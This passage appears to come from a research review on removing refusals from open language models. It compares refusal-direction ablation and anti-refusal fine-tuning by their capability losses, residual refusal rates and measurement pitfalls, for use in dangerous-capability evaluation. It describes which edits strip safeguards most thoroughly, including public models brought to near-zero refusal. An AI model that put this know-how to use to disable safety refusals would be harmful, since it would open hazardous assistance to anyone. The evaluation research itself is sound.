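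If a model still recognizes harm after its refusal direction is ablated, it can answer a request while its activations mark that request as harmful. Those activations could still dilute the answer, for example by causing the model to leave out quantities. Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't show how often this happens. Removing the recognition of harm as well would risk making the model less capable, because some of that recognition is knowledge. For example, a model that could not tell a toxic gas from a harmless one would be worse at chemistry.

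### Variants that try to preserve more

Most later versions of ablation still use a single direction but try to limit what else the edit changes. Some versions in Young's survey aim to preserve the average activation on harmless requests, which ordinary ablation shifts. Others preserve the size of the rows in the weight matrices so that activations keep their usual scale, and others protect directions linked to capabilities or writing style. Wollschläger and colleagues' search includes a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless requests. Young also tests a method that doesn't use a refusal direction but still tries to keep the model's output on harmless requests the same.

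Protecting a skill can leave some of the refusal signal in place. If the skill's direction s has a cosine of 0.3 with r̂, an edit can spare the skill completely by deleting only the part of r̂ perpendicular to s. An activation along r̂ then keeps 0.09 of its refusal readout, or a quarter if the cosine is 0.5. This avoids some capability loss, but the remaining signal may be enough to cause refusals, depending on the model. Young similarly warns that one variant's strict constraint on harmless activations may block the edit itself if harmful and harmless requests share directions.

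Young calls the evidence for these refinements thin. Blog posts are the main documentation for two of them, and the preprints he cites test models of at most 14 billion parameters. Young also found that capping how far each edit could shift the probabilities of a response's first token did not limit the capability loss, so a small shift on this measure doesn't show that a model kept its capability.

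## What ablation costs in general ability

Deleting the refusal direction changes most models' scores on standard tests very little, but a few edited models have lost a quarter or more of their score on one kind of task. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in the largest model of each of their five families, ablation barely changed scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems that take several steps). All five models' scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose popular answers are false.

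Those were chat models that started answering immediately. Later studies used newer models, other versions of ablation and harder tests. Their results range from small gains to a loss of 53 points on one benchmark.

### Most edited models lose little

Ablation could lower a score because the refusal direction overlaps with directions the model uses for other skills, or because removing any direction harms the model. To separate these effects, experimenters can delete a random direction from the same model and compare the scores. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, ran this control on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions.

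In five of the six models, deleting the refusal direction moved the score by 0.7 points or less, usually upwards. Deleting a random direction moved it by 0.6 points or less in all six. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which fell from 74.7% to 72.6% with its refusal direction deleted but scored 74.8% with a random direction deleted. This is the only hint that deleting the refusal direction reduces ability more than deleting a random one, and it is weak because the drop is 21 questions and the sampling error on one such score is about 14 questions.

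Young's 2026 study covers more methods and a wider range of tests. Young edited five pairs of open models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same developer. Four pairs, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, have 22 to 32 billion parameters per model. The fifth is a pair of small Qwen models. Young applied four methods to every model. Three delete one or more refusal directions, and the other adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs like those of harmless requests. Young also applied a fourth direction-based method to the small pair, for a total of 42 edited models. For each one, an automated search tried many versions of the edit and kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that shifted the model's responses to harmless prompts by no more than a set amount.

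Young then ran five benchmarks on each edited model and its original:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU on which the model writes out its reasoning
- GSM8K
- IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions
- HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short programs and run them to see if they work

The average change over the five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Differences of one or two points on a single benchmark are within measurement noise. Only two of the 210 scores fell by more than 8 points, both on MBPP. One version of Gemma 4 31B lost 8.4 points and one version of OLMo 2 32B lost 13.2.

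These averages are reassuring, but an edit can also preserve ability by having no effect. One of the 42 models, a version of Gemma 4 31B, refused harmful requests as often as the original did, so its benchmark scores don't show how removing refusals affects ability. A claim that a method removes refusals with little loss of ability therefore has to come with evidence of how much it reduced them.

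### Where the large losses appeared

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares publicly available ablation tools, three of which have full results on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One tool searches automatically among many possible edits, while the other two make a single pass. The table gives each original model's GSM8K score and the change after editing, in percentage points.

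| | DeepSeek 7B | Mistral 7B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 44.58% | 48.52% | 70.89% |
| Searching tool | −4.47 | −0.15 | −18.81 |
| First single-pass tool | −0.99 | −0.91 | +1.51 |
| Second single-pass tool | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.38 |

Six of the nine changes are under one point, less than the test's standard error of about 1.3. The searching tool's average loss of 7.8 points comes mostly from Yi, which lost 27% of its original score. The same edited Yi model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

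Young suggests that the mechanisms for refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap. The Yi column makes it doubtful that this overlap is a fixed property of the model, since Yi's arithmetic score rose when another tool edited it. But the study reports remaining refusals only for the searching tool. If the single-pass tools removed less of Yi's refusal, that may be why its arithmetic didn't suffer, and the overlap could still be real.

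The 18.8-point drop may also overstate the loss of ability. Each result comes from a single run on a model compressed to 8-bit precision, and the scoring accepted answers in only one exact format, so a correct answer in another format would have scored zero. In Young's 2026 study, which used uncompressed models and more flexible answer matching, none of the 42 edited models lost more than 8 points on GSM8K.

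The largest losses came from an extra edit that Young made as a control. Rescaling in Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and the two OLMo models undoes part of the deletion, so Young corrected one method for it. Gemma 4 31B then lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. OLMo 2 32B lost 13.4 points on HumanEval and 19.2 on MBPP. On the other two models, no benchmark changed by more than 8 points.

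The correction also removed more refusal from all four models, but other results in the same study show that thorough removal need not greatly reduce general ability. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's own best edit of the same original. The average scores of those four stayed within one point of the original's. The loss from thorough removal can be small or severe depending on the edit and the model, so an evaluator can't assume either without testing the particular edited model.

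### Do short answers hide the damage?

Arditi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found almost no change on MMLU, while the big losses elsewhere were in arithmetic and programming. One explanation is that ablation does slight damage everywhere, which barely affects a one-letter answer but accumulates over a long one. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, every step has to be right, and the edit leaves the model with a 99% chance of getting through each step that it would have managed before. The share of its successes that survives is then

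0.99ⁿ

If an ablated model keeps 99% of its successes on one-step problems, it keeps 0.99³⁰, or 74%, on problems that require 30 such steps. Damage too small for any multiple-choice test to distinguish from noise would therefore be obvious on a long problem.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show that a short test can miss a change. In Gemma 3 12B, they could not find a direction that removed refusals while keeping the model's other output close to the original, even after they relaxed their limit on how much that output could differ. They concluded that the edit took out "substantial benign behavioral signal alongside refusal". Yet the model's MMLU score went from 71.2% to 71.3% on a test that limited each answer to four tokens, enough for a letter.

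Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin a reply with harmful text and then asked whether they had meant to say it. Before any edit, Qwen3-14B said it had intended its ordinary replies 42 points more often than the forced ones. Deleting a random direction reduced that gap to an average of −3 points across ten random directions, while MMLU fell by only 0.6. The geometric argument that a random direction hardly overlaps with anything therefore has limits, because deleting one still changed the model's behavior in a way that MMLU does not measure.

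The best evidence on long reasoning comes from Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They ablated four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested each on three hard benchmarks with no hazardous content: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning puzzles). The ablated model scored lower than the original in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original score.

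These are relative losses, so they look bigger than Young's figures, which are in percentage points. A model that scored 50% would fall to between 35% and 47.5%. The share of ability that survives the removal, *k*, is typically about 0.70 to 0.95. The relative loss may understate the damage on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test, because guessing alone scores 25%. A fall from 60% to 50% is a 17% loss of score, but the part above chance shrinks from 35 points to 25, a 29% loss.

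GPQA Diamond is also useful for testing the explanation because its answers, like MMLU's, are single letters. If models score lower on it after ablation, the length of the final answer can't explain the drop, but the length of the reasoning before the answer still could.

Other differences between the studies might explain the losses, though. Arditi and colleagues picked a direction that changed the model's other behaviour very little. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked the layer whose direction produced the most compliance while keeping most responses complete and coherent. This looser standard may have allowed a more damaging edit. The tests are also noisy. AIME 2025, for example, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

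Some of the lost marks may also come from unfinished reasoning. On harmful prompts, the type of ablation used in the benchmark runs raised the share of incomplete responses in all four models, including from 0.5% to 2.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 2.4% to 4.1% in gpt-oss-20b. With a direction taken from a different point in the text, the rate for gpt-oss-20b reached 39.9%, and some of its reasoning looped. An unfinished solution earns no marks, even if the model could have completed it. Increases of two points are too small to explain a 30% loss, but competition mathematics may require longer reasoning than those prompts, giving the model more chances to get stuck.

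The corrected edit of Gemma 4 31B is harder to explain this way. Its average over five benchmarks fell by 21.4 points, and the four losses listed above account for nearly all of that, so GSM8K must have changed by only about 0.3 points. The model could still do multi-step arithmetic even though its programming score collapsed. If slight damage at every step were the only cause, arithmetic should have suffered too. Most of Young's 42 main edits, meanwhile, did little harm to programming.

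A long task exposes damage only if the edit has damaged something the task uses. Programming may be particularly sensitive because one wrong character can stop a program from running. The edited Gemma 4 may also have kept its ability to program but begun presenting its code in a form the test could not run. The 10-point fall in following instructions makes this plausible, but someone would have to read the failed programs to find out.

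None of these studies ran the direct test, which would give one edited model the same questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once with long reasoning. Young also switched reasoning off in the 2026 study, although two of the newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, normally reason before they answer. The small losses in that study are therefore weak evidence about evaluations that let an edited model reason at length, as tests of dangerous capabilities often do. The 5–30% losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues report are more relevant to such evaluations, even though they come from older and smaller models.

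### Two measures of how far an edit moved a model

Benchmarks take time to run, so people who ablate models usually rely on a cheaper check. It compares the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to the first token of a response. If P(i) is the original's probability for token i and Q(i) is the edited model's, the first-token KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

D = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

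where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the two models agree exactly and grows as they drift apart. Suppose the original begins its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "Well" the other 10%, and the edit changes this to 80% and 20%. Then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.037. In both of Young's studies, the published value is an average over 100 harmless prompts. The 2026 study allowed an average of at most 0.1.

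A low divergence is weaker evidence of preserved ability than it looks. It covers only one token of a response that may run to hundreds, and many responses open with the same few words whatever follows. It is also measured on ordinary prompts, so it can miss damage that appears only on difficult ones. And it changes little when two answers are almost equally likely and the edit reverses their order. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 52% and a wrong one 48%, and the edit swaps those figures, the model's top choice becomes wrong but the divergence is only 0.003.

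Young compared both measures with the change in average benchmark score across 56 edited models: the 42 main ones, the four corrected edits and ten repeat runs on the small pair. The rank correlation between first-token divergence and capability change was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to +0.24. A correlation of −1 would mean that models that diverged more always lost more capability, and 0 means no consistent relation. The two edited models with the largest losses were both within the limit of 0.1.

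The limit itself could explain part of this lack of correlation. Young discarded every edit with a divergence above 0.1, and a correlation that holds over a wide range can disappear within a narrow one. The 2025 comparison set no such limit, and its searching tool produced larger divergences. Of the three models benchmarked, Mistral 7B diverged most, by 0.317, but lost only 0.15 points on GSM8K. Yi diverged by 0.248 and lost 18.81 points, while DeepSeek diverged by 0.043 and lost 4.47. Three models are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that divergence would predict the losses better over a wider range.

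Teacher-forced divergence covers whole responses. The original model answers a set of harmless prompts, and the edited model then reads those answers token by token and assigns each token a probability, without writing anything itself. For a response with T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the divergence is

(1 ÷ T) × Σ [ln p_original(yₜ) − ln p_edited(yₜ)]

Each probability depends on the prompt and all the tokens before yₜ. A value of 0.1 means that the edited model gives a typical token about 90% of the probability the original did, since e^−0.1 is 0.905. On Young's 350 harmless prompts, values for the 42 main models ranged from 0.004 to 0.279. At 0.279, a typical token keeps about 76% of its original probability.

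Models that diverged more from their originals tended to lose more capability, with a rank correlation of −0.48 (interval −0.66 to −0.24). An evaluator could use divergence to decide which stand-ins need the closest testing, but it can't replace the testing, because the correlation leaves most of the variation between models unexplained (its square is about 0.23). The four published models that refused less than Young's best edits had higher divergences than those edits (0.085 to 0.151, against 0.042 to 0.060), but the four models' average scores were within one point of the originals'.

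Both measures count every change in wording as a departure from the original model, so some mismatch with capability is unavoidable. They register a change when a model stops adding a paragraph of warnings to its answers, even though it has lost no skill, but they barely register a wrong digit in a calculation.

### What a lower TruthfulQA score means

TruthfulQA differs from the other benchmarks because its score depends on what a model is inclined to say as well as on what it knows. A typical question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Many people wrongly say arthritis, and that answer appears many times in the writing models are trained on. Arditi and colleagues found small drops in every model family, including from 55.4% to 51.9% in Yi 34B and from 56.4% to 55.0% in Qwen 72B. They suggested that the effect might be connected with refusal.

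The fall could be due to lost knowledge. MMLU and ARC scores barely changed, so a general loss of facts is unlikely, but the loss might be limited to facts about popular falsehoods. Developers train models to reject conspiracy theories and dangerous medical myths, so what a model has learned about these claims may lie closer to the refusal direction than what it has learned about textbook chemistry.

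Alternatively, the model may still represent a claim as false but be more likely to assert it. Refusing a request and correcting a popular error are both ways of not going along with a user. If both depend partly on the same direction, deleting it would weaken both. Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation for harm, in which models complied with requests that their activations still represented as harmful.

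The test's format could also lower the score. In the version Arditi and colleagues used, the model assigns probabilities to listed options instead of writing an answer, and its score is the true options' share of the total. True options are often cautious, such as "nothing in particular happens", while false ones are often vivid. Suppose the true options get 0.55 of the total and the false ones 0.45, for a score of 55%. If the edit makes cautious phrasing 10% less likely in general, the true options drop to 0.495 and the score becomes 0.495 ÷ (0.495 + 0.45), or 52.4%. That 2.6-point fall is within the range Arditi and colleagues reported, but in this example it happens without any loss of knowledge.

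Their scores fit all three explanations, but three further measurements on the same edited model could separate them. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to sort true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. If a probe works as well after the edit as before, the information is still there, although the model may not be able to use it. The second is a version of the test with one true and one false answer, matched for length and style. If phrasing caused the fall in scores, the fall would be smaller on this version. The third has a judge mark false statements in answers the model writes in its own words. If the probe still works but these answers contain more falsehoods, the edit has changed what the model will assert.

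The distinction matters when the edited model stands in for the original. If the edit destroyed knowledge, no prompt will bring it back, and the edited model's score will understate the original's ability. If the edit made the model more likely to assert things, the effect depends on the test. It does little harm on a multiple-choice exam, where the model must pick an option anyway. In a written laboratory procedure, the edited model may make up a quantity where the original would have given the right one or answered that it didn't know. Suppose a procedure requires ten such quantities and the edited model makes up each one with a probability of 5%. Then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of its procedures will contain an error that the original would have avoided, yet a multiple-choice test on the same subject could show no loss.

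## What fine-tuning refusals away changes besides refusal

Unlike ablation, which only removes something from a model, anti-refusal fine-tuning teaches the model through example replies. Those replies contain facts, a tone and a typical length as well as a willingness to answer.

### Why the training reaches further than refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts together with the replies the model should give. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the weights to reduce

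loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The fine-tuning loss is small when the model gives every token of the reply a high probability. Suppose a compliant reply has 200 tokens and the first 10 agree to help. The other 190 also count towards the loss, so training makes that reply's facts, phrasing and length more likely too. The loss covers only the supplied examples, so it doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at other tasks.

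Fine-tuning changes weights that serve many tasks, so skills that the training examples don't exercise can get worse, which lowers scores on tests that use those skills. Facts in the examples can raise scores.

A change of style can raise or lower the score. Suppose graders check a written answer for ten points, and the original model could supply eight of them but would mention only seven. After training on short replies, the model might mention four, although it would supply the other four if asked. Training on long, thorough replies might instead lead it to mention all eight, which would bring the score closer to the original model's full capability.

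Reinforcement learning is less likely to teach the model new facts. The model writes its own replies, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that a grader rewards, so without outside tools the replies contain little that the model didn't already know. Its skills and style can still change, because the reward depends only on what the grader checks. Wallace and colleagues used this method to remove refusals from gpt-oss.

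### Llama models that knew as much but wrote worse

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares ablation with supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned some copies on a few dozen harmful requests with compliant replies, and others on up to 1,000 conversations with only safe replies. They then measured three things:

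- accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons
- compliance, the share of openly hazardous questions that the model answers
- quality, a rating by Claude 3.5 Haiku of the model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions

The safety gap is the increase in accuracy × compliance once the refusals are gone. The table gives the biology results for the copies trained on harmful requests, with gaps calculated from the published scores.

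| Llama model | Accuracy | Compliance | Quality | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 80% → 58% | 0.32 |
| 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 89% → 74% | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 93% → 70% | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 97% → 84% | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 97% → 92% | 0.65 |

In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning refusals away hardly changed accuracy but lowered quality by 5 to 23 points. They read each multiple-choice answer from the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as its first token, so neither a refusal nor a new writing style could hide what the model knew. The quality rating does depend on how the model writes. They describe it as independent of truthfulness, so a lower rating need not mean that the model had forgotten the answer.

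The training replies may explain part of the fall. In FAR.AI's published examples, the assistant agrees to help, gives little detail and asks the user for more information. A model that learned this habit could answer a trivia question badly even if it knew the answer. FAR.AI did not test this explanation. If it is right, the fine-tuned models would also score too low on long written answers about hazardous subjects, but their multiple-choice scores would still be a fair measure of what the original models knew.

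Fine-tuning eroded knowledge in some of the Qwen models that FAR.AI also tested. After training on 1,000 safe conversations, Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 61% to 53% on the cybersecurity questions, and the 72B model fell from 63% to 54%. The copies trained on a few dozen harmful requests lost only one percentage point each. Training on the safe conversations can erode refusal too. It raised the 8B Llama's compliance on biology from 0% to 86%, even though many of the safe replies refused harmful requests.

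FAR.AI concludes that the safety gap widens with model size. The gap doubled between the smallest and largest Llama models but did not grow steadily. The 70B model in the table has a smaller gap than the 8B model because the original 70B model already answered 18% of the hazardous questions. An earlier 70B release answered 39% and had a gap of only 0.34.

Accuracy × compliance after fine-tuning rose at every step in the table, from 0.33 to 0.68. Part of that rise comes from greater knowledge and the rest from higher compliance, which went from 58% to 80%. The widening gap therefore partly reflects how well this fine-tuning worked on each model. Ablation and fine-tuning left the 8B model with about the same knowledge, but ablation made it comply with 98% of the biology questions, giving a product of 0.73, compared with 0.53 for fine-tuning.

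The ablated Llama models also stayed within two points of the originals on quality, so ablation seems to do less damage here. But short trivia answers would probably not reveal the losses in long reasoning that Yamaguchi and colleagues found after ablation. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that their small datasets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

### How much ability Jinx preserved

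In August 2025, Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, introduced public refusal-removed versions of several open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. They call these versions helpful-only, although they made them from models that already refused. They say that Jinx preserves the original models' capabilities in reasoning and following instructions, and they describe the loss as "minor degradation of general ability". Their results for three of the Qwen3 models are:

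| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 84% → 0% | 86% → 0% | 89% → 0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.1% → 68.6% | 73.2% → 69.9% | 70.9% → 70.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.6% → 51.5% | 60.3% → 59.1% | 66.9% → 62.6% |
| Mathematics (LiveMathBench) | 75.0% → 63.3% | 81.6% → 81.3% | 87.1% → 80.1% |

"Minor" reasonably describes the 14B model's losses but not the 8B model's. The 8B model lost 16% of its original mathematics score, within the range that Yamaguchi and colleagues found after ablation. Chance could account for some of that drop, because the mathematics test has only 64 problems, with four attempts at each. Chance is less likely to explain why all nine ability scores in the table fell.

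None of the ability tests covers a hazardous subject. Zhao and Dong therefore show that Jinx answers dangerous requests, but not whether it answers them as well as the original model could. They describe their method only as a "relatively simple recipe", so an outside evaluator can't check whether any training text contained answers to hazardous questions.

Zhao and Dong's sample responses suggest that the recipe changed the models' style. They print one response from each of ten Jinx models, and in all ten the reasoning begins with "Okay". Four of the original models began differently on the same request. Ten examples can't establish the cause, but training on one shared set of replies would produce this pattern. If the models also learned a different way of reasoning from those replies, that could explain some of the loss in mathematics.

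### Broken answers that count as harmful ones

Style changes can also mislead the judge that decides whether a fine-tuned model has complied. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks. One task was ARC, a school science test with single-letter answers. Training on ARC raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 78% to 87%, but the model learned the format so thoroughly that it also gave largely incoherent, single-character replies to harmful requests.

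The researchers asked the models 1,840 harmful questions and labelled the replies with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. After the ARC training, the share labelled harmful rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers looked at the output and found that Llama Guard had labelled many incoherent replies as unsafe. They conclude that the classifier was misclassifying a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

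Anti-refusal training normally uses full replies, so it is unlikely to produce a model that answers in single letters. But a milder version of the same error could distort a capability estimate. Suppose a refusal-removed model answers 50 of 100 hazardous questions correctly, refuses 20 and produces broken text for the other 30. If the judge counts the broken text as compliance, the evaluator sees 80 attempts, 30 of them wrong. The evaluator may then conclude that the original model didn't know those 30 answers, when the fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to write them.

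Searching replies for stock refusal phrases causes a different error. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that this method undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. A fall in the measured refusal rate can therefore partly reflect a change in wording. The paper instead used a language model from outside the tested model's family as the judge.

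To help catch broken text, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends a second judge, trained independently of the first, that checks whether a response actually carries out the harmful request. A single letter should fail that check. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text. In their Qwen3-4B results, the share of replies labelled harmful tended to rise with perplexity. Neither check is enough to show that an answer is correct, because a fluent procedure with the wrong quantities could pass both.

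Fine-tuning may also make a model's answers less consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that research models fine-tuned on narrow data often contradicted themselves when asked the same question again, while frontier models rarely did. These contradictions concerned topics such as introspection and AI safety, so it isn't clear that technical answers would be as inconsistent. If they were, a test with one attempt per question would understate what the model could produce over several attempts.

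### Separating willingness from new skill in gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues separated training that removes refusals from training that builds skill in a dangerous subject. They gave one version of gpt-oss only anti-refusal training. For a biology version, they combined that training with expert biology data and practice using a web browser. They trained a cybersecurity version on hacking competitions. They ran the original and the altered versions on the same tests.

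This design splits a gain into two parts. The difference between the original and the anti-refusal version mainly reflects willingness, if the side effects were small. Any further gain in the biology version comes from the extra training and browsing practice. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to anti-refusal training and the browser.

The cybersecurity results support this account. The original gpt-oss never refused on those tests, so refusals were not lowering its score. Training on competitions raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, which require chaining several attack steps, every model scored 0% without hints. Most of the observed failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

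Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss models with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a helpful-only o3 for biology but the ordinary release for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other internal biology tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3–5 points above DeepSeek with browsing.

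The researchers didn't give the open competitors the fine-tuning or tools that gpt-oss received, so the comparison probably exaggerates any lead that gpt-oss had. This strengthens their conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open models. The comparison doesn't show that the competitors' worst-case capabilities were low.

They made one comparison more even by giving OpenAI's o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss. They wanted to find out whether filtering the training data had made gpt-oss weaker at biology. The two models performed similarly on biology, even though o4-mini's biology data had not been filtered in the same way. If the anti-refusal training affects both models alike, its side effects largely cancel in this comparison, but they still affect each model's individual score.

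### What the extra biology training measures

Suppose a model scores 0% on a test on a hazardous subject because it refuses everything, 30% after anti-refusal training, and 42% after further training on the subject. The 30% is the better estimate of what the original model already knew. The extra 12 points could come from facts in the further training data, from web pages the model has learned to find, or from knowledge the original had but the anti-refusal version failed to express. Only the last of these was part of the original's capability, and we can't tell from the 42% score how much it contributed.

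An attacker with the weights benefits from the full 12-point gain, whatever caused it, so 42% is the better estimate of what that attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues modelled an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. A less capable attacker might stay closer to 30%.

The 42% figure may still be lower or higher than what an attacker could reach. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so someone with better data or software might get a higher result. But the figure could be too high if the training resembles the test. OpenAI built some of its biology training data with Gryphon Scientific, which also helped create two of the tests, so the model may have improved more on those tests than it would on real laboratory work.

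Tests on which the original never refuses are especially useful because greater willingness can't explain a gain on them. OpenAI's model card says the company confirmed that the original never refuses on a test of debugging laboratory protocols. On the advice of outside reviewers, OpenAI also separated failures caused by refusal from other failures. The biology version still did worse than human experts at protocol debugging after OpenAI added training data for that skill. The shortfall must therefore come from limits in the model's skill or in OpenAI's elicitation.

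## Refusals that survive the removal

A model often still declines some requests after being edited or fine-tuned to stop refusing. The share of requests it still declines is its residual refusal. Residual refusal lowers a capability score even when the model has lost no ability. In the earlier example, stand-in B could answer 700 questions but scored only 567 for this reason.

Counting the refusals helps only partly, because the evaluator still doesn't know which refused questions the model could have answered. If an edit cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 30%, the model's ability remains uncertain by 30 points, which may be too much to tell whether the model crosses a danger threshold.

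### How much refusal remained in 32 edited models

The largest set of refusal rates for edited models comes from Young's 2026 study, in which most edits reduced general ability only slightly. Young gave every model 972 harmful prompts that hadn't been used to guide the edits, and a classifier called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model in the main study refused. The plain edit deletes one refusal direction. The adjusted edit does too, but it preserves the average harmless activation and keeps the weights at their usual scale. Weight fitting is Young's method that doesn't use a refusal direction.

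| | Original | Plain edit | Adjusted edit | Four directions deleted | Weight fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
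| Mistral Small 2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

The 32 edited models refused 32.3% of the prompts on average. Ten models refused less than 10%, and 13 refused more than 40%. The lowest and highest rates, 0.6% and 90.1%, came from two edits of the same model, Gemma 4 31B.

The 90.1% is only about eight prompts above the unedited model's 89.3%, so the plain edit probably had no effect rather than making the model more cautious. Young searched for a good version of this edit, but none noticeably reduced refusals until the model's first-token divergence from the original was about thirty times the permitted limit. The cause is unknown.

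Removing more refusals did not always do more damage to capability. The weight-fitted Gemma 4 refused 0.6% of the prompts and lost an average of about 2 points across five capability benchmarks. The corrected version of the adjusted edit still refused about 20%, and its programming scores collapsed.

Young regards these rates as upper bounds on what would remain after a stronger edit. For two of the models, other people's public edits had lower refusal rates than Young's best edits, at 1.4% compared with 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% compared with 10.8% for OLMo 3.1 32B. Without the divergence limit, weight fitting reduced the refusals counted during the search to zero for all eight models. But that count relied on stock refusal phrases, so a model too damaged to write a refusal would also score zero.

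The choice of judge adds some uncertainty. Nobody has checked WildGuard's labels on edited models against human ones. Across all 42 edited models in the study, searching the first 100 tokens for stock refusal phrases gave nearly the same average refusal rate as WildGuard, but the two methods differed by an average of 7 points on individual models.

### The same method can leave a different rate each time

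The search for a good edit involves random choices that depend on a starting number called the seed. Young repeated the ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different seed. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. After weight fitting with the original seed, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's, but the difference was 0.0 with the new seed.

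Young made each edit in the main study only once, so the table doesn't show how much those rates would vary if the edits were repeated. The repeated runs had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two separately edited models has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, and only gaps above about 26 points clearly exceed the variation between runs. The variation may be smaller, because three of the repeated runs also used a different batch size, and without them the standard deviation is 7.2 points. But one comparison suggests that larger models vary too. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B, made by weight fitting with the same default settings, refused 26.4% of the prompts, while Young's version refused 40.4%.

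The variation reflects real differences between the edited models. With 972 prompts, the sampling error on a single model's rate is at most about 3 points either way, which is too small to explain it. An evaluator can measure the residual refusal rate of a particular stand-in quite precisely, but can't reliably infer it from another edit of the same model, even one made by the same method.

A model's remaining refusals need to be measured separately, because the count from the search can be too low or too high. The weight-fitted version of Qwen3.5-4B refused 6 of the 100 prompts used in the search but 18.9% of the held-out ones. Gemma 4 31B had 28 refusals in the search but refused only 0.6% of the held-out prompts. The two measurements used different prompts and different ways of recognising a refusal, and either difference could explain the gaps.

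### A low average can hide a high rate in one domain

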